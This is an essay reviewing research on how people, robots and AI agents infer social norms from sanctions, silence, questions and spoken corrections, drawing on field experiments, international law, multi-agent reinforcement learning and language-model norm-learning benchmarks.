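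*Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) gives more detailed figures from a second experiment by the same researchers. At the two largest railway stations in Cologne, a woman threw either an empty coffee cup or a large bag of rubbish onto the platform near a passenger who was standing alone. In half of the 404 trials, she then dropped some books a few seconds later, as if by accident. 19.8% of passengers objected to the litter when she dropped no books, but only 9.4% did when she dropped them.

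About 12% of passengers helped the woman pick up her books after she had littered. In the 2014 study, 42.9% helped when there had been no littering. Many passengers were therefore apparently punishing her by not helping, but an onlooker could not tell which ones, because 57% don't help even when nobody has littered. Passengers were about 1.5 times as likely to leave the books on the ground if their owner had littered, so one unhelpful passenger is only weak evidence of disapproval. To use that evidence, a learner has to know how often people help somebody who has done nothing wrong.

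Passengers objected to the bag no more often or strongly than to the cup, even though people in a separate survey considered the bag worse. Fear of retaliation may again be part of the reason. Of the people who minded the litter but would not object, 53.7% mentioned retaliation when the survey described the cup, and 67% when it described the bag. Participants in Radkani and colleagues' experiments inferred from a harsher punishment that an act was worse, but an observer on these platforms could not have learned from the passengers' objections that the bag was considered worse than the cup.

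Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, surveyed 257 people in the Netherlands every evening for two weeks. They asked participants whether anybody had done something they thought was wrong that day, to them or to somebody else. Participants reported at least one such act in 43% of completed surveys. They had confronted the offender in 35.4% of cases, told somebody else about it behind the offender's back in 44.1%, and avoided the offender in 34.8%. These figures overlap because people could respond in more than one way. If each response is counted separately, gossip and avoidance made up about 69% of the total.

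The rate of confrontation is much higher than in Athens or Cologne, and it rises to 42.6% for acts the participant witnessed in person. But the studies measured different things. Molho and colleagues asked participants to choose the most important incident if there were several, and many offenders were friends, relatives or colleagues. Participants also described their own behaviour, and people may remember confronting someone more readily than letting something pass. Molho and colleagues note that the daily surveys could have made participants more inclined to intervene.

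The more morally wrong participants thought an act was, the more likely they were to gossip about or avoid the offender, and the less likely they were to confront them. A learner that sees only confrontations will therefore miss more of the disapproval when the norm is serious. Participants were also less likely to confront people with more power than themselves, so a junior employee's silence when the boss jumps the canteen queue is little evidence that queue-jumping is acceptable, while the boss's silence when the junior employee does it is much better evidence.

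A human newcomer can get around some of this by making friends, whereas people are less likely to confide in a delivery robot. Once her colleagues trust her enough to gossip, she may learn more over one lunch than from weeks of watching. If she stays long enough, she will also notice which of them no longer sit together.

### How international law treats silence

Lawyers face the same problem when they must decide whether governments have accepted a practice. Much of international law is custom, which no legislature enacted. *Proving Customary Norms* (Mattei-Gentili, 2026) describes the usual test, which requires a general practice among states and their acceptance of it as law, known as *opinio juris*. The practice resembles a descriptive norm, while acceptance as law is closer to an injunctive one. Mattei-Gentili argues that lawyers should infer this acceptance from the best explanation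 of what states do, including how they justify their own conduct and how they react when another state departs from the practice.

States often do not react at all. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) treats states' failure to react to a practice over time as possible evidence that they accept it as law, provided that they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

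Suppose a coastal state starts to charge foreign ships for passing through a strait. If the states whose ships pay the charge know about it and say nothing for twenty years, their silence is some evidence that they think it lawful. A state that has never heard of the charge could not have objected. A landlocked state with no ships may know about it but have no reason to comment.

The first condition matches the requirement that somebody saw the tray and could have spoken. The second excludes some people who saw it. A visitor who will never eat in the canteen again may watch a diner leave her tray and think it none of his business, and the situation gives him little reason to speak. His presence is therefore a reason to lower r₁, the chance that an onlooker objects if there is a norm.

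The Commission's conditions set a threshold for counting silence as evidence, whereas Bayes' rule weights each silence by its strength as evidence. A threshold wastes some evidence. If there is a one in five chance that anybody saw each tray, one tray without a rebuke is almost worthless as evidence, but a hundred would reduce even odds of a prohibition to about one in 180. That result depends on the one in five being right. If nobody ever looks at the trays, the hundred occasions show nothing about how people react, and a learner would do better to ignore them. The lawyers' caution therefore seems sensible when a learner can only guess who was watching.

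Neither approach easily accounts for silence caused by fear. A small state can always send its powerful neighbour a letter of protest, just as the passengers in Athens could have spoken to the litterer. But whether the state was "in a position to react" depends on how much it might suffer for sending the letter.

### Learning what one person's silence means

A learner that deals with the same person many times can find out how that person uses silence. Robert Loftin and colleagues (2014) designed algorithms for this in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. Some people who train a software agent praise it when it is right and otherwise say nothing, while others correct its mistakes and say nothing when it is right.

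A trainer who praises 80% of correct actions and scolds only 10% of wrong ones is silent after 20% of the correct actions and 90% of the wrong ones. Her silence is therefore evidence, by 4.5 to 1, that an action was wrong. If another trainer has the opposite habits, his silence is equally strong evidence that an action was right. A learner that treats silence as a score of zero misses this evidence in both cases. One of Loftin and colleagues' algorithms estimates the trainer's habits and what the trainer wants at the same time. In their user studies, people used a variety of strategies, and the algorithms learned faster than ones that treated feedback as numbers.

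This takes repeated feedback from the same person, and it assumes that the trainer is watching every action and has something to teach, which is true of few people in a canteen. Diners seldom praise somebody for returning a tray, so they are silent after most returned trays and most abandoned ones. The traveller could still use part of the idea. If one of the regulars scolds people who push into the queue or save seats for friends, she knows that he isn't shy, so his silence about trays should count for more than a stranger's.

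### Small rules that people often break

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield (2019) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that "silly rules" make it easier to see whether a group enforces its rules. Unlike important rules, silly rules have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. In the paper's model, groups with silly rules were more robust and more adaptable when something shook members' confidence in the group's stability.

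The traveller learns more about whether people enforce rules when they have more opportunities to object. Suppose the canteen has a rule against taking food from the shared dishes by hand, which somebody breaks about once a month, and a rule that diners must push in their chairs. Suppose also that people there scold 30% of offenders if they enforce rules and 5% if they don't. If one person takes food by hand and nobody objects, her probability that they enforce rules falls from 0.5 to 0.42. But if twenty people forget their chairs in the same month, in full view of others, and six are scolded, the odds that people enforce rules rise from even to about 650 to 1.

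She can then use this to interpret silence about other acts. If people who scold each other over chairs never object to whistling, whistling is probably fine.

People may enforce trivial rules more readily than serious ones, which weakens this argument. In Athens, passengers objected far more often to somebody standing on the wrong side of an escalator than to litter, and Molho and colleagues' participants confronted people less when the act seemed worse. A traveller who had learned from the chairs to expect a 30% chance of a rebuke might take silence about a serious wrong as permission. How people enforce small rules is better evidence of whether they enforce rules at all than of how often they will enforce any particular one.

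The traveller also has to know the rule about chairs before she can count the people who break it and get away with it. Most of the burden falls on other people, who have to follow and enforce rules that do no direct good. A learner can use such rules where they exist, but it would be odd to introduce them for its benefit.

### Asking

The learner could instead ask. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, tested this with Pepper, a humanoid robot. An operator drove it to two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens on a university campus. Pepper could perform six actions, including talking loudly, listening, walking and watching through its camera. In each place, it picked actions at random and asked whether they were permitted. It learned, for instance, that it could listen in a bathroom but not watch.

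Asking three questions took about ten seconds, which is much faster than waiting for someone to break a rule in front of a person who minds. Asking also reveals disapproval that people keep to themselves. An observer in the Athens metro heard six objections to 150 pieces of litter, while an interviewer found that 68 out of 75 people minded.

The main drawback of asking questions is that it tries people's patience. Ayub and Wagner limited Pepper to three questions in each place because they thought more would annoy people, though they chose the number arbitrarily. Pepper had six actions, so it could ask about only half of them in each room. After all ten visits, it had not asked about six of the 30 combinations of action and type of room.

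The method also assumes that the answers are correct. In this test the experimenter typed them in, basing them on earlier research into norms, so the test doesn't show how well passers-by would answer. Even these answers conflicted, as the experimenter said that talking quietly was not permitted in the first library but was permitted in the second. Pepper recorded its belief that an action was permitted as a range between 0 and 1, and after these two answers the range was 0 to 0.5. That leans towards "no", although the answers were evenly split. The two libraries may have had different rules, but Pepper stored one set of norms for all libraries.

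Pepper could ask only about the six actions on its list. If it had blocked a doorway or stood too close to somebody, none of its questions would have revealed the mistake, but a person telling it to move would have alerted it to a norm its list didn't cover.

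## Agents trained on records of who was sanctioned

The robot Pepper learned norms by asking about them, one room at a time. A learner could instead use a record of every occasion when one member of a group could have sanctioned another, and whether they did. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave software agents such a record in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. They suggest that self-driving cars could share databases of honking and use them to adapt to each city's driving customs.

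### Predicting what the group will punish

Vinitsky and colleagues called their design the Classifier Norm Model. Its agents live in a simple video game and can zap one another with a beam that freezes the target for 25 time steps. A second zap within 50 steps costs the target 10 points and removes it from the game for a while. An agent has a sanctioning opportunity whenever another agent is within range. The design records disapproval if the agent zaps and approval if it does anything else, whatever its reason for not zapping.

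All the agents can read the whole record. Each entry includes the context, which is what the agent with the opportunity to sanction could see just before it acted. A single image is enough to show what an agent last did in these games, because agents take on the colour of their most recent work, such as red after planting red berries. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to meeting a child with chocolate all over his face, whom you can scold for taking a cookie without having seen him take it. The colours make attribution much easier than it is in real life, as if every diner in the canteen wore a badge showing whether they had returned their last tray.

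Each agent has its own classifier, a neural network that looks at the context and estimates the probability of a zap. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly its estimates fit the record:

L = −(1/M) × Σ [z × log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) × log(1 − Ψ(c))]

Here M is the number of opportunities, c is the context of one of them, z is 1 if a zap followed and 0 if it didn't, and Ψ(c) is the classifier's estimate of the probability of a zap. If the classifier gives a zap a probability of 0.9, that opportunity adds 0.11 to the sum when the zap happens and 2.30 when it doesn't. The classifier therefore does best when its estimates match how often zaps follow each context.

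This causes a problem with norms that people seldom enforce. Suppose one diner in ten leaves a tray, people scold 30% of those diners, and they never scold anyone else. Under the formula, the classifier would give an abandoned tray a probability of 0.3. But the agents count an act as disapproved only if the probability is at least 0.5, so they would conclude that the group approves of leaving trays.

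Vinitsky and colleagues averaged the loss separately over zaps and over unused opportunities to zap, which gives the rare zaps as much weight in total as all the silences. With that change, the estimate for an abandoned tray would be about 0.93, because all the scoldings follow abandoned trays and only about 7% of the silences do. The classifier then in effect counts an act as disapproved if it is sanctioned more often than the average act. That helps with weakly enforced norms, but some acts will be sanctioned more often than average in any group, even one where people zap each other only out of bad temper.

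The last part of the design is an extra reward, Ω, for sanctioning as the group would:

- Ω = +α if the agent zaps and Ψ(c) is at least 0.5
- Ω = −β if the agent zaps and Ψ(c) is below 0.5
- Ω = 0 if the agent does not zap.

The agent learns by trial and error to maximise the sum of Ω and the points it earns in the game, with later rewards counting for less. So the designers built in a motive to enforce the group's norms but not to obey them, and the agents obey only because being zapped reduces their reward.

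### Berries and pollution

In the first game, 16 agents gather red, green and blue berries and can replant any patch in another colour. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, and by the game's growth formula, a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix. Everyone therefore gains if they agree on a colour, but half the agents get two points for a red berry and one for any other, while the other half get the extra point for green. Each agent would also rather eat than plant. In the second game, apples grow only if the agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution more than the other, and each agent would rather eat than clean.

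Vinitsky and colleagues compared agents using the Classifier Norm Model with ordinary learning agents, running the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times. With the model, the most common berry filled more than half of the field on average, and the cleaners concentrated on one kind of pollution. Total rewards were higher in both games, even after subtracting the harm done by zaps. The agents zapped each other about as often as ordinary agents did in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from a change in when and whom they zapped.

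Some runs settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If a few agents happen to plant blue early and zap those who plant nothing, the classifiers learn this pattern, and the extra reward encourages every agent to join in. An all-blue field gives every agent one point per berry, whereas an all-red field gives half of them two. The all-blue field still earns the group more than an even mix because it produces many more berries, so an agent that deviated alone would gain little and risk a zap. Vinitsky and colleagues regard this outcome as a realistic feature of the model, since human groups also keep norms that serve them badly.

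The classifiers soon predicted zaps accurately, but this is weak evidence that such an agent could learn the norms of an existing community. The agents earned rewards for zapping when their classifiers expected a zap, so their zapping moved towards the predictions. Diners in a canteen would not change their reactions to fit a robot's predictions.

Software agents can also come to share norms without sanctions. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a model in which newcomers infer rules from what experienced agents do, and no agent sanctions another. Groups that begin without any norms still converge on some. The model doesn't explain why agents would comply, whereas in the berry game the zaps give them a reason to.

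### Why the classifier had to stop learning

Vinitsky and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time in the cleaning game, with ten runs for each change, to find out which parts mattered. The penalty for a wrong zap had been twice the reward for a correct one, and making the reward equal to the penalty lowered returns slightly.

Returns were lower when each agent learned only from sanctions it had experienced itself, though the group still did better than ordinary agents. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute this to having fewer examples, which would make each agent's idea of the norm less reliable. Agents with different experiences could also form different ideas of the norm and zap each other for following their own versions of it.

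In the main experiments, the researchers stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps in the cleaning game and 100 million in the berry game. When they let its training continue, the group's returns rose sharply at first and then collapsed.

They offer two possible explanations but could not confirm either. Agents in training sometimes zap at random, and a group can learn to cooperate before it learns to stop zapping those who cooperate. The classifier might then learn from these stray zaps that the group disapproves of cooperation. The other possibility is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned because it no longer sees examples of it. Once every agent stops free-riding, there are no free riders to zap, so the classifier forgets that the group disapproves of them and free-riding returns.

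If the second explanation is right, obeying the norm removes the evidence for it. A Bayesian learner such as Cranefield and colleagues' avoids this problem because its odds of a prohibition don't fall merely when nobody has recently done the forbidden thing. Freezing the classifier also prevents forgetting, but the agent would then keep enforcing a rule after the group had dropped it.

### Zaps that express no disapproval

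An agent in either game may also zap a rival to get it away from food, and these zaps are recorded as disapproval too. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that one of the first patterns the classifiers learned may have been something like "zap an agent if it might compete with you over a visible berry". If so, agents would get the extra reward for zapping rivals to get food, as though they were enforcing a rule.

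People who infer motives would treat such zaps differently. Participants in Radkani and colleagues' experiments judged an authority more selfish when punishing served its interests, and a spectator who saw an agent zap its neighbour and then eat the nearest berry would probably conclude that the agent was hungry. The Classifier Norm Model estimates only whether a zap will come, so it doesn't distinguish zaps caused by greed from those caused by indignation.

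Vinitsky and colleagues could reply that there was nothing else to get right. They say that acts in their games have no objective normative status, and that an act is a transgression only if the group has sanctioned similar acts before. This fits the view that a norm is a pattern of sanctioning, and it may be all one can say about agents without attitudes. It works less well for people, who can tell a bully from a referee even if both push the same boy off the pitch. If people at a playground push small children aside every day to get to the swings, a learner trained on the pushing could predict it very well, but it would be wrong to conclude that small children are forbidden there.

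### Practice in punishing

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) did not require agents to infer the content of the norms, so that they could study how groups learn to enforce and obey them. Eight agents at a time gather berries worth four points each. Pink berries are poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats one, every berry it eats becomes worth only one point.

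In some groups, eating a pink berry is taboo. When an agent eats one, the other agents see it change colour, but it can't see the change itself. Agents can zap each other, which takes 35 points from the target. The agent that zaps gains 15 points if the target is marked as having broken a taboo and loses 20 if it isn't. Other groups also have a silly rule, a second taboo against eating a harmless teal berry.

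Agents in groups without taboos never learned to avoid the poison, because they ate many other berries before it took effect. Agents in groups with taboos did learn, because they were zapped soon after breaking one. During the middle of training, groups with both taboos earned more than groups with only the useful one, even though they spent effort punishing a harmless act. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, and the difference was clear in the fourth and fifth.

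Their explanation is that enforcing any taboo takes the same skills, such as spotting an offender and chasing it. A silly rule produces more offenders early on, so agents get more practice, and their better enforcement then teaches everyone to avoid the poison. When the researchers put agents one at a time in an empty room with a marked agent, those from groups with the silly rule were quicker to zap it.

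Some of the evidence for this explanation is correlational. Among the 15 groups with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early in training spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). Among the 15 groups with both taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be due to chance.

Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues had argued earlier that silly rules make enforcement easier to observe, whereas in this game the rules make agents better at enforcing. Neither benefit helps a newcomer work out what is forbidden, and these agents had little need to work it out, since they could see from the mark whom to punish.

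### Cold looks and warnings

People usually have gentler ways to object than a zap. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) compared three kinds of response in a simulated pandemic. Suppose Becka goes to a café with symptoms of COVID-19. One customer reports her, and she has to quarantine, which is a sanction. Another tells her she could end up in quarantine if she stays, which Tzeng and colleagues call a "tell". A third is cold towards her and leaves her to work out why, which is a "hint".

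The simulation has 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start, who move between home, a park, a café and a clinic. They learn by reinforcement, and quarantine costs them one point. Agents treat a tell or a hint as a forecast of quarantine, giving it 50% or 30% of the weight of the real thing. Tzeng and colleagues kept the total amount of communication equal, so a society that used hints had fewer quarantines than one that relied on punishment alone. They averaged the results over 20 runs:

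| Responses to infected agents in public | Healthy at the end | Dead | Vaccinated | Infected agents who stayed home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 41.0% | 82.4% | 61% |
| Quarantine only | 77.6% | 19.8% | 36.7% | 96% |
| Quarantine and tells | 76.3% | 20.8% | 35.3% | 95% |
| Quarantine and expressed emotions | 67.1% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 95% |
| Quarantine and hints | 97.5% | 2.1% | 93.6% | 99% |

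Tzeng and colleagues conclude that hints help norms to emerge faster, though it is hard to tell exactly why. Agents in the society with hints could also feel guilt or pleasure about their own behaviour, while those in the society with tells could not. Agents in the society with expressed emotions felt guilt too, but did not treat other people's reactions as forecasts, and they did worse than agents who faced only quarantine. So guilt and forecasts did not help much unless agents had both.

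Almost all infected agents stayed home in every society that punished them, so better compliance was not the main reason the society with hints was healthy. That society differed far more in vaccination, which the norm didn't require. The threat of quarantine may have put agents off getting vaccinated, because the prohibition applied at the clinic as well as in the café, and agents sometimes mistook healthy neighbours for sick ones. This would not explain why hints removed the deterrent.

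The simulation also leaves out much of the difficulty of learning from soft signals. Its agents always understand that a cold look concerns the illness, and they are always sincere. In real life, Becka might think that the man in the café was shy or disliked her coat. The norm was also in the program from the start, so the agents learned the consequences of breaking it without having to find out what it was.

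### Comments that moderators removed

Some records of real sanctions are large enough to train a classifier. Reddit, for example, hosts thousands of discussion groups whose moderators can remove comments, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2018) used removed comments to infer the groups' norms. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) note in *Reading the Room* that online communities often enforce their norms by removing or ignoring a contribution without explaining what was wrong with it.

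Removing a comment is a sanction, like a zap in the berry game, and the comment's text is the context. The learner has the commenter's exact words, which is much more than an onlooker in a park can recall. But a comment can break several rules, or none, and the removal doesn't show which phrase caused it. Comments that stayed up are as hard to interpret as any other absence of a sanction, because a moderator may never have read them.

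Suppose that 10 of every 100 comments break a community's rules, and that moderators remove only five of them because they read only half of all comments. A classifier that recognised violations perfectly would flag all 10, but five would be counted as errors when compared with the removals. A classifier that was worse at recognising violations but had learned which discussions moderators tend to read might score better. High accuracy on such data therefore shows that a classifier can predict what moderators do. It shows that the classifier has learned the community's norms only to the extent that removals follow those norms, and moderators may enforce rules that most members don't care about.

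Overall accuracy can also mislead when sanctions are rare. In the same community, a program that never flagged anything would agree with the moderators 95% of the time. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on zaps and its accuracy on unused opportunities. A program that never flags anything scores only 50% on that measure.

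### Language models as newcomers

The agents in the berry games began with no knowledge. Leibo and colleagues, who now include four of the researchers behind the Classifier Norm Model, object to models of this type because their results can depend on numbers the modeller picks by hand, such as the value of a berry and the reward lost through a zap. They prefer to model people as something like large language models, which have absorbed a culture before they act and choose by completing familiar patterns.

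A language model has already learned from its training data that people shouldn't litter, so a test about litter would not show whether it can learn a norm from sanctions. Two overlapping groups of researchers have therefore tested language models on arbitrary rules that could not have been in the training data.

Wynn and colleagues put a small model, Gemma-3 4B, into a small community of language models that discuss difficult exam questions. The newcomer could improve its answers by reading the reasoning of two established members, who shared it only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden norm. Otherwise they replied "No response." The 48 norms included writing more than 400 words and replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble".

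A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norm, even with a frontier model. It did much better with a "normative module", a second model that edits the newcomer's draft to suit the community. Wynn and colleagues tried several versions of the module. One imitates the members' messages directly, one first writes down a rule, and one compares acceptable messages with those that met a refusal. Success still varied greatly with the type of norm and the model used.

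The researchers then gave the established members some habits unrelated to the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a certain symbol, and the members also habitually used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The module inferred that every response must contain all four. Newcomers that followed the norm better generally copied more of these habits, and they kept copying them even when this carried a penalty. Modules that took refusals into account copied somewhat less.

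This is a very simple case of the confusion between descriptive and injunctive norms. All the members use both the symbol and the triangle, so a newcomer cannot tell from their messages alone which one matters. The newcomer has to leave out the triangle and see whether anyone still answers. Copying everything is a sensible precaution at first, and human children do it too. But Wynn and colleagues argue that children copy pointless actions because they take them to be norms, and do so less when there is another explanation or the actions have a downside.

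A newcomer that copies everything may behave perfectly without knowing the rule. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) similarly criticises research on societies of language models for often treating matching behaviour as proof of a norm without measuring what the agents expect of each other. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by asking the newcomer after every step to write down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is.

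Their newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a clothing shop, where it runs its own errands among five to nine other agents. There are 50 possible norms. Some forbid an area or a door, and others prescribe when to move, how to queue, or which seats are open to people in shirts of a certain colour. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red cross, visible to everybody, for one step. At least one of the other agents breaks it in every episode. After 200 steps, the newcomer can no longer revise its belief. It must then complete new errands without breaking the norm, both in the same place and in one with a different layout. Li and colleagues designed these tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm.

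The best of the seven language models completed its errands without a violation in 55.3% of tests. This figure probably understates how often it understood the norm, because a model can also fail by planning badly. But the conditions were very favourable for learning. Every violation brings an immediate sanction and nothing else does, so if one agent walks through a doorway and no red cross appears, that rules out any norm that closes the doorway to everyone.

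Li and colleagues found that models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves but made little use of what happened to others. This wastes most of the evidence, because over 200 steps a newcomer makes 200 moves and can watch the other agents make between 1,000 and 1,800, if they all stay. The newcomer also has to offend people to learn, which is what a care home would most want its new robot to avoid.

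Here, as in the work of Wynn and colleagues, the models were poor at connecting what others did with how the community responded. The setups differed, which may be why the newcomers in Wynn and colleagues' debates copied other agents too much. The modules in those debates were shown the members' messages and told to match them, while a newcomer in NormGym had to notice for itself that another agent's red cross was relevant.

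Li and colleagues also trained models to predict which moves the community would permit, both their own and other agents'. This is close to what the classifiers in the berry game had learned to do. The models improved somewhat, but the training hardly improved their ability to learn a new norm by watching others.

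## Learning from spoken corrections and complaints

A red cross in NormGym shows a newcomer that an agent has broken a norm, but not which norm or why anyone minds. People who object out loud often explain some of this. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) imagine a cleaning robot that picks up a mug nobody seems to be using. Somebody calls out, "Don't, that's Casey's!" If the robot had heard only a buzzer, it could have learned to leave that mug alone. From the words, it can also learn that the mug is Casey's and that this is why it should leave the mug alone.

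A spoken reason for a correction can replace a lot of other evidence. Suppose a robot is corrected for moving a mug that is red, chipped and half full. Any of these might be why the robot should not move it. If the correction were only a buzzer, the robot would have to try moving other mugs, some of them red and some chipped, and wait for more buzzes.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, distinguish instructions, which tell a learner what to do, from descriptions, which tell it what makes an outcome good or bad. They find that instructions are better only when the learner has little to decide for itself. If someone says "Don't" to a robot about Casey's mug, that is an instruction, and it is enough if someone will also be there to supervise the next mug. "That's Casey's" is closer to a description, and will still help when the robot comes across Casey's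 coat with nobody around.

Wording can also show whether a norm is descriptive or injunctive. "People here take their shoes off" describes a practice, while "take your shoes off" is a demand. The system in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) learns both kinds of norm from what people tell it in ordinary language.

### A robot that learns whose things are whose

Tan and colleagues' robot stores norms as logical rules, each of which forbids an action under certain conditions, such as "forbid trash if owned by anyone". Any action that no rule forbids is allowed. The robot also records what people have let it do, or stopped it from doing, to particular objects, and estimates the probability that each person owns each object. If it estimates a 75% probability that a wallet is Alexis's, and Alexis is the only person it knows, then there is a 75% probability that the rule forbids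 throwing the wallet away. The user sets how high this probability must be for the robot to follow the rule.

When somebody stops the robot, it looks for a rule that would explain why. It starts with the broadest one, which forbids the action on every object, and adds conditions so that the rule still covers the new case but covers as few permitted cases as possible. Suppose the robot has permission to throw away a red cup that nobody owns, and somebody then stops it from throwing away Casey's red mug. A rule against throwing away red things would wrongly forbid throwing away the cup too, so the robot prefers a rule against throwing away things that somebody owns.

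Permissions have the opposite effect and narrow the rule. Suppose somebody then lets the robot throw away Casey's carton in the recycling corner. The robot looks for a narrower rule that covers the carton and as few prohibited cases as possible, such as one about owned things in the recycling corner. It subtracts this from the original rule, which then applies to owned things everywhere else. Savarimuthu and colleagues' agents, which linked eating to sanctions as strongly as they linked littering, had no such record of permitted acts to compare.

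People can also state a rule outright. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while they are using it, so the robot adds conditions if the rule conflicts with permissions it has already received. But it does not extend the rule to everybody's stuff, because a speaker who meant that would have said so. Tan and colleagues base both assumptions on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which require speakers to be relevant and to give as much information as the listener needs. They accept that it may be right for the robot to learn the broader rule, but it will need other evidence.

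### What the robot learns from being stopped

A robot that already knows the rule can use a correction to find out who owns something. Tan and colleagues use Bayes' rule for this:

P(Casey owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | Casey owns it) × P(Casey owns it) ÷ P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot knows two people, Casey and Alex, and has one rule, which forbids throwing away things that somebody owns. It finds a mug and estimates, from where the mug is and who last touched it, a probability of 0.4 that Casey owns it and 0.2 that Alex does. Then somebody says "Don't throw that away" without giving a reason.

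If Casey owns the mug, the rule forbids throwing it away, so the first term on the right is 1. P(forbidden) is the probability, before anybody spoke, that at least one of Casey and Alex owned it. If Casey's ownership and Alex's are independent, that is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.52. The probability that Casey owns the mug therefore rises to 0.4/0.52, or about 0.77, and the probability that Alex does to about 0.38. These add up to more than one because the robot allows for shared ownership.

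Now suppose the robot has a second rule, against throwing away anything red, and the mug is red. P(forbidden) was already 1 before the correction, so the probabilities stay at 0.4 and 0.2. The mug's colour fully explains the correction, so the robot learns nothing about the mug's owner.

The calculation assumes that speakers are never mistaken or fussy. If Casey were the only person the robot knew, P(forbidden) would be 0.4, and a single "don't" from anybody would make it certain the mug was Casey's. If the robot instead assumed that people stop it from throwing away 90% of owned things and 5% of unowned ones, the probability would rise only to 0.92. The traveller in the canteen made the same kind of allowance for people who scold when no norm exists.

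The robot may also have been stopped because it lacked a rule, even though it had identified the owner correctly. Ideally it would weigh this explanation against a mistake about ownership, but Tan and colleagues saw no principled way to assign prior probabilities to the possible rules. Their robot therefore keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about owners until more than 10% of the permissions and prohibitions it has received conflict with those rules. It then looks for new ones.

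### From simulated blocks to a real robot

Tan and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five each, and nobody owned the rest. The robot had to learn not to throw away anything that somebody owned, not to pick up one particular person's blocks, and not to collect red ones. When it had been told what it could do with every block and knew all the owners, the rules it worked out were 99.5% accurate. When it had been told about only a quarter of the blocks and was 40% to 80% sure of the owners, accuracy fell to 76.1%. Assuming that everything was permitted would have been 58.3% accurate.

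Because the robot had so little information, its rules often differed considerably from the real ones, and it must have made some correct predictions for the wrong reasons. A person could correct the robot by telling it the real rule, which is much harder to do with a classifier that only predicts zaps.

In another test, the robot was ordered to throw away all 20 blocks and learned the rules from corrections as it went. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, whereas a robot that treated every action as permitted would have made 15. When the order was to collect all the blocks, it again averaged 6.3 mistakes, whereas the other robot would have made 8.75.

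Tan and colleagues also filmed the system on Baxter, a two-armed robot. Baxter tried to throw away a red object, and a user said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" It went on clearing the table but left the other red objects, which it correctly predicted belonged to the same user. Later, a second user told Baxter to throw away one of the first user's objects, and it refused and apologised. The second user then claimed to be the object's only owner, and Baxter threw it away.

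The film shows that the parts of the system can work together, but not how reliably. Baxter's last decision also exposes a weakness of learning from words, because people can easily make false claims. The second user had just tried to get rid of the object and had an obvious reason to claim it.

### How people correct robots

The teacher in the simulation corrected every mistake, so the robot could safely treat each uncorrected action as permitted and add it to its record. Human teachers are less consistent. In an experiment reported in *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), people taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. They could either tell it what to do or evaluate the action it proposed, and 89.5% of them used both methods. Their choices depended on how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done and how well it seemed to be learning. Chi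 and Malle (2023) found in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* that people's growing trust in the robot also affected their choices.

Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, studied how people respond to a robot's mistakes. Participants watched six short videos of a robot arm making a salad. It added the right ingredient in two videos and made a mistake in the other four, such as dropping onion outside the bowl or adding dishwasher pods. Some participants had to choose whether to rate the robot as good or bad or tell it how to move. They were more likely to give an instruction after a mistake and a rating after a success. People also spent longer on the mistakes and tied their comments about them to shorter parts of the video.

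So when people can say what the robot should have done, they often do that instead of calling its action bad. A learner that counted only the word "bad" would miss much of their disapproval, and might conclude from all the praise that it was doing well. It should treat "move left" as a sign that going right was wrong. But Huang and colleagues studied clumsiness more than broken norms, and they required at least one comment on every video, so their experiment cannot show when people would have said nothing.

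*Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) showed 34 participants videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of training, and asked after each one how they would help the robot to learn. Participants could answer that they would do nothing. Some gave this answer because they wanted to let the robot explore, others because they thought it had mastered the task, and one because they had run out of ideas. The robot would get no feedback in any of these cases, but only the second group thought it was behaving correctly. Participants described what they would do and never taught a robot, so the study shows which reasons people have for withholding feedback but not how common each one is in practice.

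A learner that assumes people always correct the same share of its mistakes will also miscount its mistakes when that share changes. Huang and colleagues cite Chi and Malle's finding that people gave instructions less often as the learner made fewer inappropriate responses. Suppose a nurse corrects 80% of a robot's mistakes in its first week and 20% in its fourth, because she has come to trust it and checks less. If it makes 50 mistakes in each week, her corrections fall from 40 to 10. A robot that still assumes she corrects 80% will estimate that it made only 12 or 13 mistakes in the fourth week.

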